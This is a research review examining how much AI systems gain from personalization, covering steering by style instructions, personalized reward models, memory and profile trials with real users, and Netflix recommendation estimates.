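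Gemini's steered responses beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time, slightly better than the personalized router's 65%, and steering requires generating one response per request instead of ten. Steering also worked for the five other models the researchers tried, which won between 67% and 71% of comparisons with their own unsteered responses. The advantage was smaller against a stronger model, with steered GPT-4o beating unsteered Gemini only 55% of the time.

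The instructions help only the user they describe. When scored on average tastes, the steered responses win 49% of the time, and when scored on a different simulated user's tastes, they lose 0.01 logits on average. The instructions therefore did not simply make the answers better for everyone. These results are weaker evidence that real users would benefit, because the same taste estimates produced both the instructions and the scores. The experiment shows that Gemini can follow such instructions with little loss of accuracy.

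The 1.0 logits from steering may overstate the gain from personalization, because the study doesn't compare steering with a strong enough default. The second term of the gain formula assumes a model with no instructions, but a platform could give its model one instruction based on average tastes. Arena voters tend to like longer answers, for instance, so telling the model to write more might produce some gain without any knowledge of the user.

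Routing and steering work well together. Choosing among the steered and unsteered responses of six models wins 77% of the time. Choosing among two unsteered responses from each of the same models wins only 65%, so the larger number of responses isn't the main reason for the gain. Picking one model in advance based on the user's tastes and then steering it is more practical, and wins 72%. Instructions can change links or length, and the choice of model can also reflect tastes for model attributes that the instructions leave out.

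### The importance of links

Links account for 0.47 logits (42%) of the steering gain, the largest share of any feature. If users cared half as much about links, steering and ten-model routing would each win 65% of the time. If users didn't care about links at all, steering would win 61% of the time, routing 64%, and the two combined 71%. Steering therefore helps under any of these assumptions, but its lead over routing depends on how much users care about links.

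There are enough votes to estimate the taste for links fairly precisely, since even 4% of the responses is about 10,000, but the votes are harder to interpret. Someone who asks for sources will probably prefer a response that has them. If the three prompt scores don't pick up that request, the model attributes the preference to a lasting taste and predicts that the same person wants links in a recipe or a poem too. Steering then adds links to many answers, and each addition raises the total predicted benefit.

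The choice model also gives a link the same value whether or not it works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that between 5% and 18% of the web addresses cited by ten AI systems did not work. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, the figure was about 6%, too low to change the steering result much. A model that writes addresses from memory would probably produce more broken links.

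A working link may not support the claim beside it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed votes on AI systems that search the web and found that users favoured responses with more citations. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on its site for questions about scientific literature preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Some of the measured preference for citations may therefore be a preference for answers that look well sourced, and it could weaken once users start clicking the links.

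### Would real users gain as much?

These predictions depend on users' tastes lasting. If half of the variance in every taste were temporary, the benefit of knowing the user would shrink at least in proportion to the standard deviation of the lasting part, from 0.56 logits to 0.40, and possibly to less, because weaker tastes change which response is best less often.

Some recorded preferences are unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for people in the PRISM data who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One participant rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Such cases don't show how common instability is among Arena voters.

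The models Fradkin and colleagues tested are also old. They acknowledge that the latest ones are much better, and they put more weight on their method than on the exact gains. Defaults can improve in style as well as ability. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted a similar choice model to Arena votes and estimated that the benefit to the average user rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater model intelligence accounted for 61% of the increase, which leaves a substantial part for features such as tone, readability and formatting. A better default would reduce the benefit of switching to another model, but it still couldn't satisfy both the users who want emoji and those who don't.

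Arena's visitors are volunteers who use the site for free, and other people may have different tastes. *The State of HUMAINE*, by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, covers 23,707 members of the general public in Britain and the United States. They talked to two anonymous models and chose between them. Prolific could predict 66% of the choices from the conversations. Adding information about the person, including their past judgments, barely improved the predictions.

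That is weaker evidence against large differences in taste than it looks, because the data contain only about two decisive votes per person, far too few to learn what someone likes. Prolific also says it can't tell unexplained preferences from inconsistency without asking people to repeat their choices.

Its results on length are harder to reconcile with the Arena estimates. In Prolific's data, a response one standard deviation wordier has 0.96 times the odds of winning, after accounting for model strength. For the average Arena voter, a similar increase in length multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The two studies measure length differently, and Prolific's participants judged whole conversations, which may explain some of the gap. But if the general public prefers shorter answers, both the best default and the gain from departing from it would differ from the Arena estimates.

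## Does training on one person's judgments beat training on everyone's?

A provider can learn a user's tastes by training a model on the responses that user chose. The model can be a personalized reward model, which picks among candidate responses, or the assistant itself. Either is worth the trouble only if it does better than the same kind of model trained on everyone's choices.

### Three designs

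The most direct approach is to train a separate reward model for each user, which has to learn what makes a response good from that user's choices alone. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from a single user to reach full performance. PRISM participants averaged fewer than six conversations each.

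A shared model with a *user vector* needs much less. All users share one network, which takes a short list of numbers describing the user as an extra input. Variational preference learning (VPL) calculates this vector from the user's earlier choices:

1. A language model converts both responses in each earlier pair into lists of numbers.
2. A small network turns the two lists, with the chosen response marked, into a summary of that choice.
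3. A second network combines the summaries into a best estimate of the user's vector and a measure of its uncertainty.
4. The reward model reads a new response together with the vector and returns a score.

PAL, another method of this type, describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. The mixture gives a point in the same space as the responses, and responses that match the point better score higher.

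*Reward factorization* assumes that everyone judges responses on the same few qualities but weights them differently. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. The reward of user u for response y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

where the φs are base rewards that all users share and the ws are the user's own weights. A pooled reward model is the special case with one base reward that everyone weights equally.

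Suppose there are two base rewards, brevity and warmth. Response A scores 2 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth, and response B scores 0.5 and 1.5.

| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 33% |

If half of all users are like Ana and half are like Ben, A gets 56% of the votes, and a model trained on everyone's votes gives A to both groups.

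For a new user, the system has to estimate only two weights, one for brevity and one for warmth. Response A leads by 1.5 on brevity and trails by 1 on warmth, so someone who picks A probably cares at least two thirds as much about brevity as about warmth. A good next question would compare two equally brief responses that differ in warmth. PReF similarly asks about whatever is most uncertain in its estimate, and 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. It also penalizes large weights, a form of shrinkage that keeps a few answers from producing an extreme estimate.

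PReF learns the base rewards from users' recorded choices, so nobody has to name them in advance. It arranges the choices in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It then finds a few patterns that reproduce most of the grid and trains a network to predict them for new responses. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to label the patterns afterwards, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal". Using more than about six base rewards added little.

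### Simulated users have tidy tastes

Shenfeld and colleagues ran their main tests on simulated users. For the first dataset, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two assigned traits, such as preferring concise and formal responses. Every user judged the same 100 pairs of responses. After ten answers from a new user, responses chosen with PReF won 83% of comparisons with the original model's responses, against 80% for VPL and 59% for PAL. PReF's win rate was over 25% higher than a pooled reward model's. Separate models for each user did badly with so few answers and needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

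The second dataset is called PRISM, but GPT-4o generated its judgments by playing the 1,500 PRISM participants based on their profiles. This was necessary because PReF needs many people to judge the same pair, which the participants had not done. GPT-4o produced about 110,000 judgments, or roughly 73 per user. On this dataset, PReF improved on the pooled model's win rate by around 10%.

These tests favour personalization. The researchers generated response pairs that contrast on the relevant traits, and a simulated user applies its traits to every prompt, whereas real people choose less consistently, as the Arena estimates showed. In the PRISM version, the researchers also told GPT-4o to consider only which response was better for this user, not which was better in general, which is what a pooled model is good at predicting.

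Lee and colleagues tested a reward factorization model that also estimates its uncertainty about each user. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, it predicted 95.3% of choices correctly, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model. On real PRISM ratings, the figures were 61.8% and 60.1%, so its lead shrank from about five points to less than two. PReF did much worse in these tests than in Shenfeld and colleagues' own. For simulated users who were not in its training data, PReF predicted 81% of choices correctly, nine points below the pooled model.

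### Predicting real people's choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on real judgments from Arena and PRISM. The paper's own method, SynthesizeMe, prompts a language model to guess why a user made each choice and keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. It uses these to write a short description of the user, then adds a few revealing examples of past choices. A reward model or a prompted language model can use both to judge new responses.

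In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test a model that writes out its reasoning. For each request, P-GenRM infers what the user wants in that situation, lists weighted criteria and scores both responses against them. The table shows how often each model predicted the user's choice. The Arena and PRISM benchmark rows all use the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

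| Test | People and judgments | Pooled | VPL | PAL | Best personalized result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena benchmark, Ryan and colleagues | 131 people, median 7 pairs | 68.3% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 69.7% (pooled model plus SynthesizeMe) |
| PRISM benchmark, Ryan and colleagues | about 720 people, median 22 pairs | 64.3% | 58.2% | 54.2% | 63.1% (pooled model plus SynthesizeMe) |
| Arena benchmark, Zhang and colleagues | same | 67.2% | 58.1% | 57.3% | 72.7% (P-GenRM) |
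| PRISM benchmark, Zhang and colleagues | same | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.7% | 65.3% (P-GenRM) |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | mean 5.7 conversations | 60.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.8% |

On the benchmark, VPL and PAL score 5 to 13 points below the pooled model, partly because the pooled model was trained on more data. It needs no history for any user, so Ryan and colleagues could train it on the full datasets, including people with only one or two judgments. Adding SynthesizeMe's descriptions of users to the pooled model made no detectable difference. The descriptions helped more when the judge was a prompted model without this training, raising its accuracy on Arena from 54% to 62%. Training on the population's choices still improved accuracy more than the descriptions did.

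P-GenRM is the best evidence that personal data can improve on a pooled model. Part of its lead may come from reasoning before it scores, which the pooled model doesn't do, and Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the same system trained without user histories. When they replaced the user's own history with those of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so the user's own choices contributed to its accuracy. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the lead over the pooled version was between two and three points on both datasets.

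A coarser version of the idea is to train one model per group of similar people. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 raters, who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, into two groups. The wider dataset has about 2,000 training judgments per rater, far more than Arena or PRISM. A pooled model was right 52.1% of the time, and the two group models were right 53.2% and 52.7%. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't report the pooled model's accuracy on each group. More importantly, the pooled model barely beat chance. Lee and colleagues' pooled model reached about 60% on comparisons from the same source, so a better pooled model would probably help these raters far more than the grouping did.

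### How the choice of test changes the answer

Ryan and colleagues built their benchmark to be hard for a pooled model. They started with 33,000 Arena pairs and kept only users with at least five pairs. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove requests on which reasonable people would agree, such as sorting a list of numbers, and removed pairs on which five AI judges all agreed. This left 1,338 pairs, or 4% of the original. In PRISM, which steers people toward values and controversy, 24% of pairs remained.

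*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from Ryan and colleagues' PersonalRewardBench, contains 2,830 questions from as many users. Each question comes with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to each question that follows the list and one that avoids it. Human raters scored how well the responses met the user's criteria, giving those that follow the list between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and those that avoid it about 1.5.

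The best model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. The models had no information about the user in this test, though Ma and colleagues present the result as a failure to personalize. The models could do better than chance because what one user wants covered often overlaps with what anyone would want. The raters also found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0), so the pairs differ in more than personal fit.

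For the same reason, the results for personalized models on this benchmark provide little evidence about personalization. VPL beat a pooled model by six to ten points in two of three subject areas, but its input did not include the user's profile. PAL's accuracy was close to 50% throughout. Adding raw profiles made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned the profile into a list of likely criteria.

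A lead of one or two points seems a reasonable estimate for a personalized reward model on ordinary requests. Among Arena users with at least five pairs, 13% of pairs survived the later filters. If P-GenRM's 5.5-point lead applies to those pairs and it has no lead on the rest, its overall lead is about 0.7 points. The same calculation for PRISM, with a 2.0-point lead on 32% of pairs, also gives about 0.7. The real figure is probably higher, because the filters make mistakes and some of the discarded pairs must involve taste. Lee and colleagues' 1.7 points on PRISM falls within the estimated range.

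A lead of that size would be hard to notice. Suppose each reward model picks one of two responses. If both pick the same one, they tie. If they differ, exactly one has picked the response the user prefers. The personalized model's win rate is therefore 50% plus half its lead in accuracy, or about 51%. Choosing among more responses could raise the win rate, as could having hundreds of judgments per person instead of a few dozen at most. The gain should also be larger on subjects people disagree about. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compared eight personalization methods on three datasets and found performance gaps of up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed.

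### What 530 people preferred

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether people prefer an assistant tuned to them personally. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk with four assistants side by side, without knowing which was which:

- the standard version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Meta had already tuned on general preference data
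- the same model after further training on all PRISM participants' ratings
- the same model after further training on those ratings plus a learned vector for each participant
- a prompted Llama model whose instructions described the participant

Only one of the two models tuned on PRISM ratings was tuned per person, though it still used the same weights for all users. The personal part took up as much of its input as ten tokens of text. Both models learned by direct preference optimization, which makes chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable without a separate reward model.

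| Assistant | Share of first choices, opening response | Rating compared with standard model (0–100 scale) | Hypothetical weekly payment compared with standard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled tuning plus personal vector | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Standard | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People preferred the tuned models to both alternatives, but about three quarters of the gain came from pooled data. On the opening response, the personal vector added 0.11 logits, a 53% win rate over pooled tuning, which was at the edge of statistical significance. When participants ranked the assistants after longer conversations, there was no detectable difference between the two tuned models. The personal data averaged only about 46 ratings per person and were two years old. The data's age may not have mattered much, since 92%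 of participants agreed that their written preferences from 2023 still applied.

Length explains much of the rest. Opening responses averaged 355 characters from the tuned models, 306 from the standard one and 262 from the prompted ones. For every 100 characters of extra length, a response's odds of coming first were about 57% higher. At that rate, length alone would multiply the pooled model's odds of being chosen over the standard model by 1.25, and the actual figure was 1.31. For prompting, the predicted figure was 0.82 and the actual one was 0.80. A provider might get much of the pooled gain by asking the standard model to write slightly longer responses. The personal model's lead over the standard one held up better than the pooled model's after adjusting for length, which suggests that the vector captured something besides length.

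Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same four conversations. The simulated users ranked the assistants in roughly the same order as the real participants, but they put pooled tuning ahead of personal tuning. They agreed with the real participant about which of two assistants was better roughly 61% of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed with each other about 79% of the time. Simulated users can therefore show that one assistant is much better than another, but they are unreliable for detecting a difference as small as the one between personal and pooled tuning.

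### Does this count against steering?

The prompted assistant's poor showing in PRISM-X does not necessarily contradict the prediction by Fradkin and colleagues that steering would win 68% of comparisons, because that prediction was for a few concrete style requests given to Gemini. Half of the prompted participants in PRISM-X got a Llama model that was given only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, and had to infer their preferences from these. The other half got one that was also given a summary of their stated preferences and past choices.

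Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompting conditions minimal, but demographic prompts received an average rating of 52 and the fuller summaries 59. The personally tuned model averaged 65, which puts the standard model at about 59. So the summaries seem to have had no effect, while the demographic facts made the responses worse. Neither result shows how real users would respond to a stronger model following a short list of style requests.

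A small trial by Shenfeld and colleagues combined training with steering. They asked 28 volunteers (25 in the paper's breakdown of results) to choose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 choices to learn each volunteer's weights, and the other 15 compared a personalized response with GPT-4o's ordinary one. They couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they had it rewrite its response under various instructions, such as "be concise and formal", and used the learned weights to pick a rewrite. The personalized responses won 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

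In this trial, the learned rewards identified what each volunteer liked, and instructions produced it. The trial didn't compare these rewrites with ones that most volunteers would have liked, so part of the 67% may reflect a better default. Giving each volunteer some rewrites picked with another volunteer's weights would have shown how much of the 67% came from personalization.

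## Do people find assistants with memory or profiles more useful?

Commercial assistants mostly personalize by giving the model extra text about the user, not by training it on the user's choices. People say they want tailored help. Kirk and colleagues compared how returning PRISM participants described their ideal assistant in 2023 and 2025, and the share asking for personalized guidance rose from 42% to 50%. In several studies, researchers have now asked people whether giving the model this extra text improves its answers.

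### Memory applied to people's own questions

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the raters were the people whose memories the models used. Each of the 87 participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to extract a profile, a set of preferences and 100 recent questions, then added events from the past month. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with nine retrieved memories and once with none. The answer without memory is a reasonable population default because the same model wrote both.

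The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories. The win rate in the table counts a tie as half a win.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same | Win rate for memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% | 51% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 48% |
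| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% | 43% |

If the 821 usable judgments were spread evenly over the three instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of at least five points. The first two rows could therefore reflect no difference or a small gain, and the loss in the third is probably real.

The questions were not typical, because for each participant an AI judge had picked the 15 out of 100 where memory changed the answer most. On the other 85, the answers with and without memory would have been more alike, so memory would have mattered less. The selection may also have favoured answers in which the model brought in a memory that didn't belong, which would make memory look worse than it usually is.

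Results differed between models. Under the middle instruction, memory won 56% of comparisons for Claude, 55% for GPT-5.2 and only 36% for Gemini. No weighted average of the three models' results matches the overall row, so the two sets of figures must cover somewhat different judgments. But the Gemini result is too far below 50% to be sampling error, and it suggests that the same kind of memory can help or hurt depending on the model.

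Many participants clearly preferred answers with memory or answers without it, so an assistant would do better if it could predict when to leave memory out. The researchers trained a reward model that correctly predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences. If users prefer memory in half of those cases, and an assistant serves the memory answer only when the reward model scores it higher, users would get the default answer half the time and prefer the memory answer in 73% of the rest. Counting the default answers as ties, the win rate would be about 61%. But strong preferences made up only 35% of the judgments. If the predictions were no better than chance on the others, the overall win rate would be about 54%. The assistant would also have to write two answers to every question.

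### Five days of advice

Side-by-side comparisons can miss benefits that build up as an assistant learns about someone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind with 992 participants and preregistered main analyses. Each participant was randomly assigned one of three chatbots and spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking with it about a set relationship topic, such as boundaries or forgiveness. One chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another read summaries of the person's earlier sessions, and the third read a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, work, hobbies, values and recent life events.

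Participants rated their chatbot as more useful each day, whether or not it was personalized. Without personalization, the rating rose by 0.12 standard deviations per session, or about half a standard deviation by the fifth day. (A standard deviation here is the ordinary variation in one person's ratings from session to session.) Neither memory nor the profile detectably changed how fast ratings rose. The memory group's ratings rose slightly faster, by 0.18 points per session instead of 0.14. Given the margin of error, memory's effect on ratings by day five could be anywhere from a slight decrease to an increase of about a third of a standard deviation.

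That comparison is a good test of memory, whose benefit should start at zero and grow, but a poor test of the profile, which was complete on the first day and should have helped by a similar amount throughout. The paper doesn't report whether average usefulness differed between the groups. The closest evidence is how people rated the chatbot's competence after the first session, when the profile and control groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations. The groups also didn't differ detectably in how much they liked the chatbot or how appropriate they found its behaviour.

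Participants noticed the personalization but did not have a higher opinion of the chatbot as a result. Their ratings of how well it seemed to know them and tailor its answers were 0.67 standard deviations higher with memory and 0.79 higher with the profile.

The largest difference in how people responded to the advice was that, after the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to act on it than the control group, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the profile. The memory chatbot had no memories yet, so it differed from the control only in its instructions, which said that very few responses should be generic and that it should match the user's tone. Since the two drops were nearly equal, the instructions probably explain most of the profile group's drop as well. Akbulut and colleagues instead suggest that advice can feel presumptuous when a chatbot seems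 to know too much too soon. A control chatbot with the same instructions and an empty profile would have separated the effect of the instructions from that of the profile.

The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a random person with personalization would have about a 58% chance of giving a higher rating than a random person without it. The trial would probably have missed a benefit as small as the one in PRISM-X, where the personal vector beat pooled tuning 53% of the time on opening responses.

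### Seven amounts of memory

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed people for much longer. From November 2025 to February 2026, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with "Luke", a companion built on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, and rated each of their 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. Luke always had a summary, up to 150 words long, of past conversations. The study randomized in each session whether Luke could also read the most important past messages, or ten past messages retrieved for their similarity to the current one.

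In the table, recall accuracy is the share of factual questions that the model answered correctly on three existing memory tests. Satisfaction is measured in standard deviations from each user's own average.

| What Luke could read about the past | Input text, compared with the summary alone | Recall accuracy | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary only | 1.0× | 19.7% | +0.02 |
| Summary and the top 10% of messages | 2.9× | 40.4% | +0.05 |
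| Summary and the top 50% | 11.9× | 65.9% | +0.02 |
| Summary and all messages | 22.0× | 70.1% | −0.04 |
| Summary and ten messages retrieved from the top 10% | 2.3× | 40.6% | +0.04 |
| Summary and ten retrieved from the top 50% | 2.5× | 61.0% | −0.04 |
| Summary and ten retrieved from all messages | 2.1× | 63.7% | −0.02 |

Recall more than tripled, but satisfaction stayed about the same. The satisfaction figures exclude 11 people, most of whom gave nearly the same rating every time, but including them doesn't change the result. The data rule out a difference of more than 0.25 standard deviations between the summary and any larger memory. The study had only a 21% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed one of that size.

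Every version of Luke had the summary, so the study can't show whether memory is better than no memory. It shows that these users gained little or nothing from additional memory, even with 22 times as much input. Yet the summary left out many details that additional memory could have supplied. Sumida and colleagues checked 72 moments when a user referred to the past, and the summary covered at least half of the relevant facts in only one. A rough outline of someone's life may be enough for most diary conversations.

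### How often does memory matter?

Sumida and colleagues had GPT-5.4 search the transcripts for explicit references to earlier conversations, and human annotators checked the results. There were 147, or one for every 73 user messages (1.4%). Luke started 66 of them by bringing up something from the past. In the other 81, about 0.75% of user messages, users raised the past or reacted to being remembered, mostly by repeating something they had already told Luke.

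Users referred to the past in 48 rated sessions. In 11 of these, Luke's reply showed that it remembered, and users rated their satisfaction with those sessions 0.56 standard deviations higher than with the rest. This evidence is suggestive at best. One method of estimating the margin of error gives a range of 0.12 to 0.98 for the difference, but the ranges from two other methods include zero. Nobody randomized whether Luke's replies drew on memory, so something else may explain the higher ratings.

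Even if good use of memory caused the whole difference, the average session would barely improve. Those 48 sessions are 3.8% of the 1,270 in the analysis. Going from never using memory well to always using it well would raise average satisfaction by

0.56 × 0.038 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

A study would need about 35,000 sessions per condition to detect that effect reliably, and this one had about 180. The true effect could be larger, because the search missed occasions when memory would have helped but nobody mentioned the past. Memory probably also matters more often to people who work on the same project with an assistant every day.

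People respond to memory when a study makes it central to the interaction. *M2HRI* (2026) compared robots with and without long-term memory in an experiment whose statistics imply 15 participants. The robots with memory scored 0.80 standard deviations higher on how natural the interaction felt. The effects on recall and on awareness of the user's preferences were far larger, but those two ratings mainly confirm that the memory worked.

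### Recalling a fact and using it

Luke often had the right information but didn't use it. With all past messages available, the model correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts behind the 72 moments, but it mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its replies. One user planned to relax with music Luke had recommended. Luke replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and named no music, although the same model could list the artists when asked.

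The 71-point gap exaggerates the failure, because Luke had instructions to reply in one or two sentences, and even a friend with a perfect memory wouldn't list every artist. A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the topic. Luke's replies did so 22% of the time with all past messages and 24% with the summary alone, so the extra memory still made no difference.

A better model or a better memory system helped much more. In later tests on the same moments, GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time, whether it had the full history or only the summary. Mem0 and Letta, two widely used memory systems, raised the original model's success rate to 58% and 57%. The diary users never saw these replies, so the tests don't show whether the replies would have satisfied them more. Even when a separate step extracted the relevant details and gave them to the original model as notes, the reply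 left them out in 37 of 48 cases.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, divided personalization into three stages and had people check the results of each:

1. **Extracting facts.** A model listed what it could infer about users from their past conversations. With real conversations, annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts compared with conversations written by AI. Overgeneralizing was the most common fault, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French".
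2. **Selecting facts.** Given a new prompt, annotators considered about 20% of a user's facts relevant to the answer. Five language models considered 40% to 60% relevant.
3. **Using facts.** The models wrote one answer with the relevant facts and one without any. Annotators judged the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases.

The 54.6% includes ties, so it doesn't mean generic answers usually won. On average, annotators slightly preferred the personalized answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the generic ones from two open models.

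In the third stage, the models received only facts that annotators had marked as relevant. Poor selection therefore can't explain the weak result, and a complete system would probably do worse. Annotators accepted 58% of a sample of 250 extracted facts. Of the facts selected by the most precise of the five models, 37% were relevant. If the two kinds of error are independent, only about 21% of the facts that reach an answer are both sound and relevant.

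Both early stages can improve considerably. Checking the extracted facts and revising doubtful ones raised acceptance from 58% to over 90%. Training a small model on the annotators' judgments raised the share of relevant selections from 27% to 61%. Together, these changes would raise the 21% to about 55%. Zhang and colleagues had less success with the last stage, where reward models trained on human ratings only weakly predicted new ratings.

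The form in which a model receives information about a user may matter too. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models choose which of two answers better suited a fictional person, and checked the choices against those of nine human evaluators. Models that could retrieve pieces of the person's stored data did about as well as models that knew nothing about the person, while models given a written profile did better. In one example, a user from Northeast China asked what to eat after skiing. The system retrieved notes about a weight-loss diet but not where the user lived, so it couldn't consider the cold climate or the local food.

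The comparison favours the profile because Tao and colleagues had used the same profiles to write many of the answers. It also tests whether a model can recognize a suitable answer, not whether a user would be happier with it. MemUse provides some support from real people, since adding retrieved messages to Luke's summary didn't make users more satisfied.

### Whose judgment counts?

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three hired annotators judged answers on behalf of users they did not know. The users' conversations came from a public collection, and the new prompts came from a separate dataset. Zhang and colleagues write that the user should ideally be the judge.

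Outside raters may undervalue answers written for someone else. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator without the user's profile preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator could see the profile, the figure fell to 54.8%, which is still a majority. The people who judged answers based on their own ChatGPT memories didn't clearly prefer personalized answers either, so the use of outside raters can't fully explain why personalized answers didn't do better.

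AI judges, by contrast, tend to overrate personalized answers. All the judges Zhang and colleagues tested rated these answers more highly than people did. Several open models gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning", but this made almost no difference to human annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI judges also chose the answer that used memory much more often than users did. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges predicted users' satisfaction with personalized research reports no better than always guessing the more common verdict. A test that relies on such judges is likely to overstate memory's value to users.

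### Facts about the user and tastes in style

The 68% win rate that Fradkin and colleagues predicted for steering is far above anything that memory or profiles achieved in these studies, but it is about preferences in style. The two long trials mainly tested whether knowing facts about someone's life improves a chatbot, and kept style nearly constant. Akbulut and colleagues told all three chatbots to keep responses short, avoid emoji and use lists only when essential. Luke aimed for one or two sentences with everyone. A user who likes long, structured answers couldn't get them in either trial, so the flat results are not evidence against the predicted gain from style.

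Tastes also tend to matter more often than facts about the user. A taste for short answers can affect almost every reply, while a user's job or holiday plans affect only a few. When a fact does matter, the user often supplies it. Someone who wants advice about a difficult sister will describe her, and a chatbot without memory can use that description for the rest of the conversation. *UXBench Pro* found that a profile adds less as the conversation itself becomes more informative. In such cases, memory mostly saves the user typing, which may barely affect satisfaction ratings.

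Users also care how an assistant learns about them. Participants in PRISM-X rated six personalization methods on usefulness, comfort and control. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system, such as stated preferences and ratings of answers, averaged 74 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52. Participants considered chat history useful but felt it gave them less control.

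## How much has personalization been worth in recommender systems?

The trials of memory and profiles in assistants involved at most about a thousand people. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, products or articles a website shows each visitor, have a much longer record, and companies have tested them on millions of users. Many of these tests compared a tailored list with a list of the most popular items, which is a recommender's version of a population default.

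### Netflix with a less personal homepage

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, most of them Netflix employees, estimated how much less people would watch if the homepage knew less about them. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a choice model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who had some 7,000 films and series to choose from. Each day, a user watches one title or nothing. Roughly,

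utility of a title = (user's current tastes × title's characteristics) + (bonus if the homepage recommends it) + noise

The model learns the tastes and the characteristics from what people watch. The bonus depends on the title and its position on the page.

Netflix recommends crime dramas to people who like crime dramas and would have watched some of them anyway. To separate the effect of the recommendations from that of viewers' existing tastes, the researchers used the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations to learn from it. They also checked their model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed certain kinds of titles more often than usual. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

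The researchers then simulated three simpler systems. In the table, engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and the third column is calculated from the second.

| Recommendations | Engagement, compared with the current system | Share of the current system's gain over random | Concentration of viewing on a few titles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random titles | −16% | 0% | −2.5% |
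| Most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | 25% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | 75% | +37.5% |
| Current system | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Matrix factorization, the technique behind reward factorization, describes each user and each title with a short list of numbers. Netflix used it around 2015. The current system raises engagement by about 14% over the popularity list (100/88), and matrix factorization achieves two thirds of that increase. Ten years of better algorithms may account for less than the remaining third, because the researchers simulated a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization.

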